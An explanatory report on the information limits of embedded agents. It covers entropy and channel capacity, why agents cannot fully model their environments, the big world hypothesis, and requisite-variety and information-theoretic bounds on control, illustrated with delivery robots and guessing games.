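# Bounded information in embedded agents: why agents are simpler than their environments and how they cope with limited channels

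## What it means for an agent's information to be bounded

An embedded agent, such as a bacterium, a person or a robot, is a physical part of the environment it observes and acts on. It senses only a small part of its surroundings, remembers only some of what it senses, has little time to reason about what it remembers, and can change the world through only a few outputs. Researchers have studied these limits in cybernetics (the science of control and communication in animals and machines), information theory, economics and, more recently, agent foundations (the attempt to define exactly what an agent is). In all these fields, they face the puzzle of how agents get by, often rather well, in surroundings far richer than anything they could record.

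### One loop and its four limits

A delivery robot is carrying a parcel across a city. Its camera captures a few metres of pavement. Software uses the image to update the robot's memory, and a planner uses that memory for a fraction of a second before a command goes to the wheels. The robot rolls forward and the loop repeats with a new view of the city, which has kept changing in the meantime.

Facts about the environment reach the agent through its observation channel, which has a limited rate. If a crew closes a street three blocks away, the agent's current observation doesn't depend on the closure, so no amount of processing that observation will reveal it.

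The agent state is everything the agent retains from its past that can affect what it does next. For the robot, this includes the address, the map, a note that the last crossing was flooded, and any software settings that earlier training changed, since those also affect its next move. If the robot's camera picked up a closed street yesterday but the robot kept no trace of it, that observation can't affect what the robot does today.

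An agent can lack computation even when it lacks no facts, though the two shortages are easy to confuse. A chess player sees the whole board, but Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) puts the number of legal continuations over the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, at about 10<sup>24</sup>, far too many to examine. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme case in which an agent might have the true physics of its universe and the exact starting conditions, and still be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. Similarly, a robot may hold in memory everything it needs to find the quickest route, but the traffic light changes before it finishes planning.

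An agent's actions are also limited. The robot can go forward, turn left, turn right or wait. Even with perfect information about the lorry blocking the street, it has no command that moves the lorry. Simon's simplest example of this kind of limit is an organism's top speed, which restricts the alternatives open to it.

Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, writes the whole loop as four probabilistic rules. Slightly simplified, with the symbol ~ meaning "has the distribution", they are:

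- observation: $O_t \sim p_O(\cdot \mid X_t;\ c^O)$
- update of the agent state: $S_t \sim p_S(\cdot \mid S_{t-1}, O_t, A_{t-1};\ c^C)$
- action: $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid S_t;\ c^A)$
- the world's response: $X_{t+1} \sim p_X(\cdot \mid X_t, A_t)$

Here $X_t$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, and the three $c$ terms are the capacities of the sensors, the internal machinery and the outputs. The policy $\pi$ is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks actions from what it knows. Its only input is $S_t$, so anything in the city that influences the robot's next turn must come through $O$ and fit into $S$. Memory and computation share a capacity term in this notation, but Csaky also penalizes the agent for its activity, with separate rates for observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory.

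An environment is partially observed when the agent's observation does not determine the environment's state. The robot sees a clear pavement, but the street ahead could be open or closed.

### Counting in bits

Suppose that roadworks leave open exactly one of four routes to the customer's door, and that each route is equally likely to be the open one. The robot's uncertainty has a size, which information theory calls entropy:

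$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 p(x)$$

For four equally likely states the entropy is 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the state. Prior knowledge lowers the entropy. If the robot knows from past roadworks that the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits before it looks at anything.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

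$$I(X;O) = H(X) - H(X \mid O)$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called it equivocation, and Csaky uses it to measure how poor an agent's sensors are. A yes-or-no sensor has two possible outputs, so it passes at most 1 bit per reading, and whether it passes that much depends on the question it answers. A sensor that answers "Is the open route one of the two northern ones?" passes exactly 1 bit and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A sensor that answers "Is route A open?" passes only 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually no, which leaves three candidates.

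Noise also reduces the information a channel delivers. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) gives the example of a channel that carries zeros and ones in equal numbers and garbles one symbol in a hundred. Of the one bit in each symbol, 0.919 bits get through, rather than 0.99, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. The share of correct symbols is generally a poor measure of information received, since someone who guesses at random gets about half of them right without receiving any information.

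Channel capacity is the most mutual information a channel can carry, per use or per second, over all the ways of using it. The noiseless yes-or-no sensor has a capacity of 1 bit per reading, and a sensor with Ashby's error rate has a capacity of 0.919 bits. Ten noiseless readings a second can carry at most 10 bits a second. If the robot points the sensor at the same unchanging barrier for the whole second, the last nine readings add nothing. Ashby reports Shannon's theorem that with enough spare capacity, a sender can encode messages so that the share of errors is as close to zero as one likes, even over a noisy channel. This encoding causes a delay while enough symbols accumulate, which may be too long for an agent that has to move before the light changes.

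The same measures apply to the agent's state and commands. An agent state with eight possible values carries at most 3 bits about everything the robot has ever seen, and a choice among four commands carries at most 2 bits. Even this small robot has 4<sup>8</sup>, or 65,536, possible deterministic policies, because each policy assigns one of four commands to each of eight states.

Csaky measures the reach of an agent's actions by adopting a quantity called empowerment, the channel capacity from the agent's action sequences to its later observations. A robot that chooses among four commands at each of two steps has sixteen possible sequences, so its empowerment is at most 4 bits. In a fenced alley where every sequence ends in the same view, its empowerment is zero, however many commands it has.

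Limits on sensing and memory also interact. If exactly one of four equally likely routes is open, a robot that gets a single noiseless yes-or-no answer can pick the open route at most half the time. A second question lets it identify the route, but only if it still remembers the first answer when the second arrives. A robot that acts only on its latest answer will still be right at most half the time, however many questions it asks.

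These calculations don't measure how useful information is. A bit about the colour of the customer's door counts the same as a bit about which street is open, even though the colour doesn't help with the delivery.

### Supplying more, or using it better

If closed streets keep making the robot late, its designer can fit a longer-range camera or load the road crew's schedule before the robot sets out. Both give the robot information it lacked. Alternatively, the designer can leave the hardware alone and have the robot do more with it. The robot could ask about the northern pair instead of route A, which gains 0.19 bits per reading, or store the name of the closed street and discard the picture.

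Ashby made nearly the same distinction when he asked how a small regulator (whatever acts to keep some quantity within limits) could cope with a very large system. One option is to lower the standard of success, which he thought somewhat trivial. Another is to increase the regulator's capacity, which he said nobody should forget but did not discuss in detail. He was interested in a third case, where the disturbances vary less than they seem to. For example, eight streets that may each be open or closed seem to require 8 bits, too many for a robot with a 3-bit memory. But if the city has a single road crew and so exactly one closed street at any time, there are only eight possible situations, which the robot can represent in 3 bits.

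Simon also simplified the agent's goal. A man selling his house might regard any offer of $15,000 or more as good enough and anything less as not. He then doesn't have to rank every possible outcome, and he can focus his inquiries on options that might lead to an acceptable one. Simon gave two reasons why this two-valued scale can work, even though a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. First, offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A threshold lets him do that, though how to set it rationally remains a question. Second, if extra money matters less and less above a certain point, the two-valued scale is a fair approximation of the full one.

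In the chess example, Simon cut the 10<sup>24</sup> continuations to fewer than 100 by looking for lines that lead to clearly won positions and dropping a candidate move once he found a good reply to it. He tried this on two middle-game positions, so the figure is only an illustration. He also pointed out that the method works only if enough of the truly won positions can be recognised as won, which depends on chess rather than on the player.

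Adding channel capacity is sometimes the right solution. Ashby thought it was even easy inside the brain, since the cortex could usually get more capacity by taking over more nerve fibres. But that was a 1950s conjecture about internal wiring, and widening a channel at one point in the loop often just moves the bottleneck. A camera with ten times the resolution still feeds the same 3-bit memory and the same planner, and the traffic light still changes just as fast.

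The distinction between supplying information and using it blurs when agents can alter themselves. In Csaky's full model, some actions change the agent's own capacities, so the agent does part of the designer's job. Csaky predicts that such an agent will widen its sensors and outputs until the resources required outweigh the gain. According to Csaky, agents that never widen them despite clear gains, or that widen them too far however much that takes, would count against this prediction. It is still a hypothesis in a working draft. From here on, this report is about how agents can better use the information they get, and getting more information is one of the choices they can make.

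### Where the questions came from

Ashby was a psychiatrist who wanted principles for restoring a sick organism of "fearful complexity" to normal function. He asked what all of a machine's possible behaviours are and why only some of them occur, rather than what it will do here and now. For example, a biologist of the older school asks why an ovum grows at all and answers with fats and enzymes, while a cybernetician takes the energy for granted and asks why the ovum becomes a rabbit and not a dog or a fish. Information theory suits this kind of question because it always deals with sets of possibilities. It led Ashby to a law that the amount of control a regulator can exert depends on the information it can transmit.

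Simon criticised the "economic man" of economic theory, who has ample knowledge of his surroundings, a complete ranking of outcomes and the skill to compute the best choice. He asked what rational behaviour would look like for an organism with the access to information and computing power that organisms actually have. He argued that there was no evidence that people perform the classical computations in choices of any complexity. He said his own alternatives rested on "casual empiricism" and common experience, and he made no claim about how often people use them.

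That paper dealt with the organism, and Simon turned to the environment in a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956). He asked how simple a choice mechanism could be and still produce the adaptive behaviour we see. He answered that organisms "satisfice", meaning that they do well enough without optimising, and that they can do so because their environments have properties that make choice simpler. The paper included a model of an organism searching for resources. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer implementation of that model, demonstrates how much vision and fairly direct movement matter to search when resources are rare.

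*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) approaches the subject from the theory of artificial intelligence and contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only through a screen and acts on only through a controller, and he can hold the entire game in his mind. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a good theory for agents like Alexei. It is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it could not be part of any of those environments.

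In their MIRI essay, Demski and Garrabrant want to understand Emmy, their embedded agent, as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, who is separate from his environment. They list four properties of embedded agents: they lack well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and consist of parts similar to the rest of the world. Of these properties, being smaller bounds the agents' information, because it rules out an accurate, detailed model of everything. Simon sought procedures that organisms might really run, whereas Demski and Garrabrant say explicitly that their answers need not be runnable, as long as they explain the phenomenon.

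*The World Is Bigger!* (2025), a later paper on agents that never stop learning, also addresses this limit. Earlier work in that field explicitly capped the agent's capacity. In *The World Is Bigger!*, the environment's own dynamics simulate the agent, so the agent is limited because it is part of the environment, and the experimenter doesn't need to add a cap.

The lack of input and output channels is a problem for everything above, because capacity is a property of a channel, and a channel needs two ends. Suppose that forty delivery robots in the city run the same software. When one turns left, any other in the same situation also turns left, and it is unclear whether the first robot observes the second robot's turn or performs it. Ashby met a similar problem in separating disturbances from the systems they disturb, where an observer can often draw the boundary in several equally reasonable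 places. He thought that some boundary, even an arbitrary one, must be drawn before anything definite can be said.

The number of bits an agent holds depends on where the analyst draws the line between agent and environment. Suppose a robot's map is stored on a server across town. An analyst who counts the server as part of the robot finds a large agent state with a slow internal link. Another analyst, who leaves the server out, finds a small robot that observes its map by radio. They can disagree about how much the robot remembers even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

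## Why an agent cannot hold a full copy of its environment

The two analysts who disagreed about the map server drew the robot's boundary in different places, but both left nearly the whole city outside it. Wherever the boundary goes, the agent is part of its environment, and the seemingly obvious conclusion that it can't hold a full copy of that environment is mostly right. But "simpler than its environment" can mean several things, and each argument that agents are simpler supports only some of those meanings.

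### Counting states

Suppose a world consists of 12 switches, each on or off, and an agent is made of 10 of them. The world has 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 possible states and the agent has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. A full copy would need a different agent state for every world state, but the agent has only a quarter as many states as the world, so each must stand for four world states on average.

An agent recording the state the world was in a moment ago doesn't have to divide its own states evenly among the world's. It could give 1,023 world states a label each and group the other 3,073 under the last label. This would work well if the 1,023 came up nearly all the time, but very badly if all 4,096 were equally likely.

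The count is compatible with the agent knowing everything outside itself, since only two switches lie there. The agent can keep two of its own switches blank and then copy the outer two into them, which leaves it eight to spare. Copying works because it ties the agent's two switches to the outer two, so of the 4,096 combinations, only the 1,024 in which the copy matches the original can now occur.

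For the agent to be unable to copy even its surroundings, they must be bigger than it is. In a world of 30 switches, the same 10-switch agent has 20 switches outside it. Those have 1,048,576 possible settings, so each of the agent's 1,024 states stands for 1,024 of them on average. Counting shows that a finite agent can represent only a limited amount, but not whether a real agent's surroundings exceed that limit. *The World Is Bigger!* also proves that agents simulated by their environment have such a limit.

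### The agent in its own map

The agent that copied the two outer switches still lacks a full model of its world, because the world includes the agent. MIRI's essay on world models points out that a completely detailed self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent. In the 12-switch world, the agent used two of its ten switches to copy the outer ones, so it has only eight left to describe all ten of its own.

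Adding memory doesn't help, because a full self-model must include the added memory too. Suppose a designer adds ten switches to hold a copy of the original ten. The agent now has twenty switches, so a full self-model takes twenty, and adding twenty more makes it an agent of forty. The delivery robot's map has the same problem, since a complete map of the city would include the robot, its memory, the map in that memory, and so on without end.

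A model is useful to an agent only if some other part of the agent can consult it. An agent's whole state is trivially a perfect model of the agent, just as a stone's state is of the stone, but the agent can't use this model because no other part of the agent is left to consult it.

Even with enough room to store a full copy of its environment, an agent can fail to predict it accurately when its predictions affect what they predict. MIRI's essay describes someone drawing a map of a road that is still under construction, knowing that the builders will see the map and build to prove it wrong. No map of the final route can be accurate, however large the paper. The same problem can arise when two players of rock-paper-scissors each try to outguess the other.

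In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) generalized the limit on self-knowledge by showing that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. This holds whether the system is classical or quantum, deterministic or random. The basic idea is that two states of the whole system can differ somewhere but be identical within the observer. The observer's instruments, notes and brain are then the same in both states, so any conclusion that depends on them is the same too.

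In the switch world, this means flipping one of the outer switches and leaving the agent alone. An agent that copied the outer switches a moment ago now has a wrong copy, and nothing in its own state reveals the error. It can look again, but a switch can also flip after the second look. The words "all" and "present" therefore matter in Breuer's result. The result allows an observer to tell many states apart, and this argument doesn't rule out an accurate record of the past.

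Breuer also inferred that observers can't measure Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), he added that a measuring apparatus can systematically give the wrong state for the joint system made up of itself and the object it measures.

### Fractals, self-printing programs and simple laws

A part can sometimes match the whole. Some fractals contain exact miniature copies of themselves, and every whole number can be paired with its own even number (1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on), although the even numbers are only some of the whole numbers.

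Besides logic, the counting argument needs the premise that the agent is finite, since an infinite set can be matched one-to-one with a part of itself. This premise is safe because, as Li (2026) notes in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, an unbounded agent would need infinite energy and infinite physical extent. Much of Li's preprint is speculative, including its claim that physical limits make language and logic necessary, but this step doesn't depend on the rest. An infinite environment only makes the mismatch worse, as in *The World Is Bigger!*, where environments have infinitely many states and each agent has finitely many.

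Breuer's reasoning applies even to an infinite observer. Such an observer is still in one state at a time, so if the rest of the world can vary while that state stays fixed, the observer misses the variation.

Computer programs seem to offer a counterexample to the self-model regress, because a program can contain its own source code. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem (1938) guarantees that for any computable operation on program texts, some program performs that operation on its own text. The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

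Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print this twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it, including the quotation. The same words are used twice, first as the instruction to follow and then, inside the quotation, as the text to apply it to. No copy has to contain another copy, so there is no infinite regress.

The delivery robot can therefore use Kleene's theorem to carry a complete listing of its own software without a regress, and reason about what that software would do. But the regress still applies to the robot's full running state, which is the current value of everything in its memory and isn't in the listing. If the software takes up 1 megabyte and the working memory is 1,000 megabytes, the listing fits easily, but a full record of the working memory would take all 1,000 megabytes and leave no room to use the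 record. The robot could instead try to recompute its state by simulating itself from start-up, but the simulation also needs working memory and in general falls further behind the robot with every step.

One objection is that if the laws of a universe are simple, a statement of its physics and starting conditions could be short enough to fit in the memory of MIRI's agent, which knows both. But the agent may still be unable to work out everything that follows from them. *The World Is Bigger!* uses Conway's Game of Life as an example environment. It is an endless grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Although this rule fits in a sentence, the grid can run any computer program.

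To predict a cell's colour one step ahead, an agent needs the colours of 9 cells. For two steps it needs 25, and for a hundred steps it needs a square of 201 by 201, or 40,401 cells. An agent can hold a simple starting pattern in memory, but it still has to work through the steps. Some questions about a pattern's eventual fate have no general method of solution, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops. An agent inside the grid also computes using the grid's own steps, so if it needs fifty of them to work out the world's next step, that step has already happened by the time it finishes.

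So a small agent could have a complete description of a large world and still be unable to work out from it whether the street ahead is open.

### Three meanings of "simpler"

An agent can be simpler than its environment by having fewer possible states, by having a shorter description, or by doing less computation.

The counting argument and the self-model regress both support the claim about states. Breuer's result supports the related claim that the agent's state leaves out some differences in the whole, even when there are infinitely many states. The reply from simple laws supports the claim about computation. Whatever the agent computes is part of what its environment does, so the agent can't do more computation than its environment.

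None of these arguments shows that the agent has the shorter description. The usual measure here is algorithmic complexity, which *The World Is Bigger!* defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and then stops:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|c| : U(c) = x\,\}$$

Here $U$ is a universal computer, $c$ is a program and $|c|$ is its length. Choosing a different universal computer changes the result by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$.

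By this measure, a part can be more complex than the whole. For example, a program of a line or two can produce the list of all 1,000-bit strings by counting from 0 to 2<sup>1000</sup> − 1 and printing each number as 1,000 binary digits. The list therefore has a short description, but most of the strings on it do not. There are fewer than 2<sup>990</sup> programs shorter than 990 bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a program that short. If the list is the world and one typical string is an agent's memory, the agent has a far longer description than its world.

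The short program is of little use to that agent because it describes every string on the list equally well. To single out one string, the agent has to add that string's position on the list, which generally takes about 1,000 bits. Similarly, a robot that knew only the laws of physics would not know which street it was on, because those laws apply equally to every street.

### The big world hypothesis

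An agent made of 10 switches in a world of 12 is smaller than its world, but the difference barely limits it. How much smaller real agents are than their worlds is an empirical question. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. It holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, and will remain so as computers grow.

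The hypothesis concerns what the agent can do as well as what it can store. Amii, a research institute in Alberta, summarises an earlier talk in which Javed claimed that the agent can't represent the best policy or the optimal value function, even with infinite data. The optimal value function gives the reward that the agent can expect from each situation if it acts as well as possible. The agent doesn't have room to store either the policy or the function.

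In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called the gap between an agent and its environment obvious, because the world contains many other agents. He cared what his interviewers were thinking, for example, and no simulator could supply that. He also mentioned the friction and wear in a robot's motors, which affect how it moves but which a small program will get wrong.

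Other agents are also a reason to expect the gap to persist as hardware improves. If forty delivery robots in a city all double their memory, each still shares the city with thirty-nine others, which are now harder to predict. Better sensors, such as a sharper camera, also give each robot more detail to represent, which uses up some of the added capacity.

These are reasons to believe that the world is big, but they don't yet show that a robot needs to predict the other thirty-nine robots in detail to deliver a parcel. Sutton and Javed are also advocates of this view, since they founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning.

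B. T. K. Leung's economics paper *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) makes the claim about growth exact. In its model, a decision-maker with bounded memory tries to learn which of many possible states is the true one, and both the number of states and the memory grow. If memory grows faster than the number of states, the smallest achievable loss goes to zero. If it grows no faster, the loss doesn't vanish, and under an extra assumption it eventually rises even though the decision-maker has more memory.

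The extra assumption is that no vanishingly small share of the states accounts for a substantial part of the probability. This rules out the case in which the switch world was nearly always in one of 1,023 states. A growing memory might keep pace with a fast-growing world if most of the growth were in states that almost never occur. The big world hypothesis therefore requires a world with many situations that the agent will actually meet.

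Some researchers now deliberately build the hypothesis into their experiments by constraining their agents. Levandowski, D'Eramo, Javed, Sutton and colleagues, who organised the 2026 workshop *RL in Big Worlds*, describe such constraints as a way to represent the difficulties of learning in the real world. This makes the hypothesis a useful working assumption, but poor performance under constraints the experimenter chose is not evidence that those constraints are realistic.

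### When the solution is small

The opposing view is that, although the world is enormous, many real tasks have simple solutions, and an agent with capacity to spare can find one and stop learning. For example, a thermostat keeps a room warm without representing the weather, the furniture or the people in the room.

*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis on agents that face tasks they weren't trained for, includes a relevant experiment, though it was run for another purpose. The experiment compared ways of controlling the heating and cooling of three simulated buildings. One controller was a generic on-off rule of the kind found in most equipment. Another, used as a benchmark, was a learning agent that had trained for ten simulated years in each building.

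| Building | Measured variables | Emissions with the simple rule (tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>) | Emissions with the pre-trained agent (tonnes of CO<sub>2</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar centre, Denmark | 59 | 19.74 | 19.75 |
| Office block, Athens | 56 | 9.61 | 8.08 |
| Mixed-use building, Athens | 37 | 68.09 | 45.49 |

The size of a building's environment was a poor guide to the size of the solution. In the seminar centre, ten years of training brought no improvement, because it was cold enough outside that the best policy was to heat for most of the year. The trained agent cut emissions by about a sixth in the office block and by a third in the mixed-use building. The mixed-use building had the fewest measured variables, but it was the only one where the agent controlled air flow as well as temperature settings.

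Sutton could fairly answer that a simulated building is a small world. The thesis partly supports him, because it also argues that many important domains can't be perfectly simulated, and that simulators learned from data can be badly wrong outside their training conditions.

Sequoia's Sonya Huang raised much the same issue in the interview, noting that newer self-driving car companies train largely in simulation, apparently with success. Javed replied that engineers must have built the simulator, found where it differed from real roads, and corrected it several times. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is on real roads. Javed's reply is plausible, but it mostly concerns who does the adapting. If engineers can keep a simulator good enough to train a competent driver, the driver itself may have all the capacity it needs.

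Psychologists have a version of this dispute. Dubova and Sloman (2026), in *Excess Capacity Learning*, observe that most work on human learning assumes that scarce resources force people to compress what they experience. They distinguish three levels of capacity: constrained, which is too little to record every detail of past experience; sufficient, which is just enough; and excess, which is more than enough. They take inspiration from double descent, the finding that some artificial neural networks generalise best when they are far larger than their data requires.

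The Santa Fe Institute's *Upending assumptions about learning, inspired by an AI phenomenon* (2026) uses a bad burger to compare learners with constrained and excess capacity. A diner with constrained capacity remembers only that she likes burgers, while one with excess capacity also remembers the day of the week she ate a bad one, which seems irrelevant until it turns out to indicate which chef was cooking. The evidence that people learn this way is only suggestive so far. They often memorise redundant information and form more complicated interpretations than they need. Dubova and Sloman offer their framework as a way to test the idea.

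A learner can have excess capacity in this sense even in a big world, because Dubova and Sloman measure capacity against the learner's past experience, while Javed and Sutton measure it against the world. The diner, for example, may have room to remember every meal she has eaten and still be unable to model the kitchen.

For a single task, one can measure how the error changes as the agent's capacity grows. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes that a test environment for continual learning should have no diminishing returns to capacity, and gives the example of an environment where the lowest possible error is $1/c$ for an agent of capacity $c$. Doubling the capacity always halves this error, although the absolute gain shrinks each time. In a task with a small solution, the error would stop falling once the agent was big enough to hold that solution. The error can also stop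 falling because the agent's sensors miss something it needs to know. If a robot's sensors never report a closed street, a larger memory won't help the robot avoid it.

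## What control requires of an agent's channels and model

How much an agent must sense depends on what it is trying to control and on how close the environment would come to the desired state without the agent. A thermostat can keep a room warm using only a temperature reading, but a robot can't steer around a closed street if its sensors never detect closures. Several theorems give the minimum information an agent needs, in bits. Others address whether an agent that controls its environment well must also have a model of it.

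### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Suppose the delivery robot has a faulty wheel. On each block, the wheel pulls the robot to the right by a whole number of centimetres from 0 to 7. The robot has two possible responses, steering straight or steering 4 cm to the left. If it can tell how strong the pull is, it should steer straight for pulls of 0 to 3 cm and steer left for pulls of 4 to 7 cm. It then finishes each block 0, 1, 2 or 3 cm to the right of its line, so eight disturbances lead to four outcomes.

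No other rule for using these two responses leaves fewer outcomes. At least one response has to deal with four or more of the eight pulls, and under a single response, different pulls leave the robot in different places. This is a case of Ashby's law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinguishable possibilities. The law has a condition, which is that for any fixed response, different disturbances produce different outcomes. When the condition holds,

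$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

Subtracting 1 bit of response from 3 bits of disturbance leaves at least 2 bits of outcome. The robot would need eight responses to finish exactly on its line every time.

The condition fails if a high kerb runs along the right side of the street. The robot can then steer hard right on every block and end up against the kerb whatever the wheel does, so the kerb lets one response turn eight disturbances into one outcome.

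The law counts only the number of responses the robot has, but those responses help only if they carry information about the pull. A robot that can't sense the pull has the same two responses. If it always steers straight, all eight outcomes remain. If it picks a response at random, it can end up anywhere from 4 cm left of its line to 7 cm right, which makes twelve outcomes.

### Information and entropy reduction

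The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much the information helps. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treat control as making the state of a system more predictable, which means lowering its entropy. Let $X$ be the state before the agent acts, $A$ the action and $X'$ the state afterwards. Their theorem is

$$H(X) - H(X') \;\leq\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max} + I(X;A)$$

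The left side is the entropy the agent removes. The first term on the right is the most that any blind policy could remove, where a blind policy is one whose actions carry no information about the environment's current state. The second term is the mutual information between the state and the action.

In the faulty-wheel example, each response only shifts the robot sideways, so no blind policy can remove entropy. A choice between two responses carries at most 1 bit about the pull, so at least 2 of the 3 bits must remain, which agrees with Ashby's count.

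To prove the theorem, take all the states in which a policy picks one particular action, such as steering left. Within that group the policy does the same thing every time, so it is equivalent to a blind policy that faces a narrower range of starting states, and it can't remove more entropy than the best blind policy. Averaging over all the actions gives

$$H(X \mid A) - H(X' \mid A) \;\leq\; \Delta H_{\text{blind}}^{\max}$$

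Knowing the agent's action cannot, on average, increase uncertainty about the result, so $H(X')$ is at least $H(X' \mid A)$. Replacing $H(X' \mid A)$ with $H(X')$ and adding $I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A)$ to both sides gives the theorem.

An agent can reach this limit. Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, which a controller can either leave alone or flip. If the two states are equally likely and the controller reads the state perfectly, it can always produce a 0, so 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong 1% of the time, it delivers 0.919 bits of information. The controller then fails to produce a 0 in 1% of cases, which leaves 0.081 bits of entropy, so it has removed 0.919 bits, the same amount the sensor delivered.

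An agent can also waste information. Suppose the robot is typically 10 cm off its line, its position sensor is typically wrong by 10 cm, and the two errors are independent and bell-shaped. Each reading delivers half a bit. If the robot corrects by the full reading, it replaces its own error with the sensor's and gains nothing. Correcting by half of each reading instead cuts its typical error to about 7 cm, a reduction of exactly half a bit. Touchette and Lloyd derive the general rule, which is to multiply each reading by $P/(P+N)$, where $P$ is the variance of the robot's position and $N$ is the variance of the sensor's error.

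### The five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, illustrates it with a guessing game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and the player submits a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000; otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing should submit any string except 00000, for example 11111. The output is then 00000 in two of the 32 cases (when the computer picked 00000 or 11111), and the entropy falls from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the first few bits copies them and fills the rest with ones.

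| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Entropy of the output (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first bit the agent sees removes less than a tenth of a bit of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.83. This is compatible with the theorem, which limits the total entropy removed rather than the contribution of each additional bit. Here the agent uses 5 bits of information to remove 5 bits of entropy in total.

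The blind term in this game is 1 bit, although the blind player above removed only 0.06 bits. The term is larger because the theorem uses the most uncertainty that any blind policy could remove, across all possible starting distributions. For example, if the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, submitting 11111 would always produce 00000 and remove the full 1 bit of uncertainty.

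The theorem can therefore show that an agent has information, but it often proves less than the agent has. An observer who sees a player bring the entropy down from 5 bits to 2.83 can conclude that the player's strings carry at least 2.17 − 1 = 1.17 bits about the computer's, although the player saw four bits. A better test is to have the computer pick only strings that end in 1. The same player then always matches, which removes 4 bits of entropy and proves at least 3 bits of information.

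The inequality would be false if it compared the player with a blind player who faces the same starting distribution, though that comparison would be more natural. Suppose a wrong guess instead makes the computer output a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks one of two such strings with equal probability. A player who sees which one it picked uses 1 bit of information and leaves no entropy. A blind player can do no better than submit one of the two and be wrong half the time, which leaves about 3.48 bits, so seeing 1 bit improves the result by 3.48 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's inequality still holds because a blind player who faces only one possible string can always match it, which makes the blind term zero rather than negative.

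### How 50 bits can open a million-bit channel

John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations, asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain from one more bit of observation. He conjectured that the agent gains at most one bit, but then accepted a counterexample.

Suppose a channel can carry a million bits but requires a random 50-bit password. The agent submits a message with a guess at the password, and the channel outputs the message if the guess is right and a string of zeros otherwise. An agent that doesn't know the password guesses it with probability 2<sup>−50</sup>, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit of the output. An agent that has observed the password controls about a million bits, so observing 50 bits increases its control by nearly a million bits.

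This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem because Wentworth measured control differently. He imagined giving the agent a random goal and measuring how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. This counts how many different outcomes the agent can choose between. Touchette and Lloyd measured how predictable the outcome is. Without the password, the output is almost certainly all zeros. An agent that knows the password and always wants the same message also produces a predictable output. The password therefore makes almost no difference by the entropy measure, but it lets the agent choose which output to produce.

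The million bits of control come from the agent's goal, not from the password, and they pass through the agent's output, which must be wide enough to carry a million-bit message. The 50 bits matter so much because somebody built a lock that responds to them. The agent must also know that the lock exists and how it works, and the count of 50 bits doesn't include that knowledge. But locks are common enough for the example to matter in practice, and it shows that the width of an agent's observation channel puts no general limit on how much the agent can influence its environment.

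### Goals other than predictability

Low entropy is often a poor description of a goal because a predictable outcome can be a bad one, as when a robot drives into the same canal every day. A 2026 forum post from a fellowship at Dovetail Research, an agent foundations group, proves a version of the theorem for agents that aim at a particular distribution of outcomes.

In the post's main example, an agent has to go outside to complete a task. It can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella in the rain or without one in dry weather. If rain and dry weather are equally likely, the old theorem doesn't imply that a successful agent knows anything about the weather. An agent that always stays at home fails every time, so its result is predictable and it removes the full bit of entropy without looking outside. An agent that succeeds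 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits. Because the blind term is larger than the entropy the successful agent removes, the guaranteed minimum of information is negative.

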